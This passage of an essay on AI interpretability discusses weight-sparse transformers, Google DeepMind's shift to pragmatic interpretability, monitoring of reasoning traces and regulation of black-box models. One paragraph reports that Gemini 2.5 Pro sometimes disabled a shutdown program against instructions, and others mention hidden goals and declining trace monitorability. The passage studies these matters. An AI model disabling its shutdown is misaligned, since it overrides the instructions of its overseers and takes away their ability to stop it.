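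In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reply that Chirimuuta confuses understanding a model with understanding the brain. A neuroscientist may learn more about the brain from a model that is hard to interpret than from an easy one, provided that she can interpret it with effort. This is a good defence of networks as tools for neuroscience. But Crook and Kästner grant that how well an individual model predicts may trade off against how easy it is to understand, and so they concede most of Chirimuuta's point for cases where the network itself is the thing to be explained.

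### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much performance language models lose when they are made easier to interpret. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each unit then had few connections, so the model had less opportunity to spread a concept over many units.

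The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the circuit with the fewest connections that still performed well when they froze everything outside it at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, or *dense*, model that predicted code equally well.

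One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, another records whether the mark was single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the text. The researchers could also explain how a model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages the output of a bracket detector over all the text so far and compares the result with a cut-off.

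That explanation implies that the model will mistake long nested lists for simple ones. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the cut-off is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list has one opening bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list has two and an average of 0.2. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has dropped to 0.05, so the model should close it as if it were a simple list. Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made it too, so explaining the readable network had also revealed a fault in ordinary ones.

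Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. A model that would cost $10 million to train as a dense network would cost $1 billion to $10 billion as a sparse one. If loss falls as a power of computation with an exponent of about 0.05, as many scaling studies report, a sparse model trained with the same computation as a dense one would have a loss 26% to 41% higher (100^0.05 ≈ 1.26 and 1000^0.05 ≈ 1.41). These estimates are rough because nobody knows whether the same factor of 100 to 1,000 would apply to much larger models.

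Engineers might reduce some of the inefficiency of sparse networks, such as that caused by units that stop working during training. But Gao and colleagues think sparse networks will probably never be as efficient as dense ones or match the most capable models. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in small models, explaining a circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those seemed simple.

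Some results suggest that the method can do more. When the researchers made the network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became more capable and easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists this approach and more efficient training methods as the two ways forward.

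For large language models, cost alone is enough to explain why companies don't build readable ones. A company that paid 100 times as much for the same ability could not compete on price, however much it cared about understanding its models. Displacement may have raised that cost, since engineers have spent many years making dense networks efficient and far less time on sparse ones. Nobody knows how much cheaper sparse models would be if they had received the same attention.

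### A change of strategy at Google DeepMind

Even researchers whose job is to explain networks have to decide which explanations are worth the effort. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability. A researcher on the team now usually starts with a practical goal, such as detecting whether a model is lying, and looks for a *proxy task*, an objective test on current models that measures her progress. She tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning trace. If she is exploring out of curiosity, the team wants promising signs within about two weeks.

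The team was disappointed by the results of ambitious research, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still made significant errors, with no sign that better designs would remove them. Existing methods struggled with agents and long reasoning traces, and the team saw no indication that readable networks would become efficient enough for the most capable models. It also takes seriously the possibility that AI as capable as people will arrive within two to five years, so it values research that is useful soon.

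One of its investigations shows how simple an explanation can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning traces and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They tested this explanation without examining any activations. They added an instruction that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

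The new strategy arguably displaces explanation with performance. A two-week limit favours questions with quick answers, and a theory that needed ten years of groundwork would produce few promising signs in its first fortnight. The team also thinks people should judge reverse-engineering by its results on practical tasks. That is close to instrumentalism about explanations, the view that they matter only for what engineers can do with them.

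But the team also gave lower priority to reducing the errors of sparse autoencoders, which it knew how to do, after detectors built from the autoencoders' features did worse than a simpler method on unfamiliar requests. If it had only been following the easiest measure of progress, it would have continued that work. Many of its proxy tasks also test understanding directly, for example by having researchers find a model's hidden goal or predict which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The decision about autoencoders therefore looks like a sound response to evidence.

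The team's wider advice to the field is less well supported. A few years of disappointing results with some methods are little evidence of whether complete reverse-engineering is possible, and Leo Gao still thinks it worth attempting. Google DeepMind allows for this by calling ambitious work one bet among several and recommending only that more researchers take the pragmatic approach. It also notes that the Anthropic team behind the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 works differently, following its curiosity and using objective tasks mainly as a final check. That team has early access to new models, where there is more to discover, so researchers elsewhere may not have the same success with its approach.

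### Pressures in favour of explanation

Nguyen argues from the history of the field and Rudin from particular systems, but some cases count against displacement. OpenAI paid for research on a type of model that it had little prospect of selling. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it and published results that made the model look less safe than its test scores did. A company that cared only about performance would have had little reason to do either. Neither case shows how large a share of its effort a company gives to explanation, so figures for how companies divide their staff and money between performance and explanation would be a better test of displacement than any single episode.

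Some developers also try to keep reasoning traces readable. OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, which means giving up one way to improve how the traces look. It considers the traces useful for monitoring now but calls relying on them completely a brittle strategy. The reported decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra suggests that avoiding such training may not be enough to keep the traces informative.

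The law can make explanation a condition of using a system. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. People often describe the regulation as creating a right to an explanation, but Rudin pointed out that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. If it does not have to be, a company can comply with a plausible story, which costs much less than finding out how its network works.

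Rudin suggested two stronger rules for high-stakes decisions. The first would forbid black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The second would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The first rule would probably have kept COMPAS out of the courts, but it would not currently affect large language models, because no interpretable model matches them. Under the second rule, the developer of a language model would have to train an interpretable alternative and publish how much less accurate it was.
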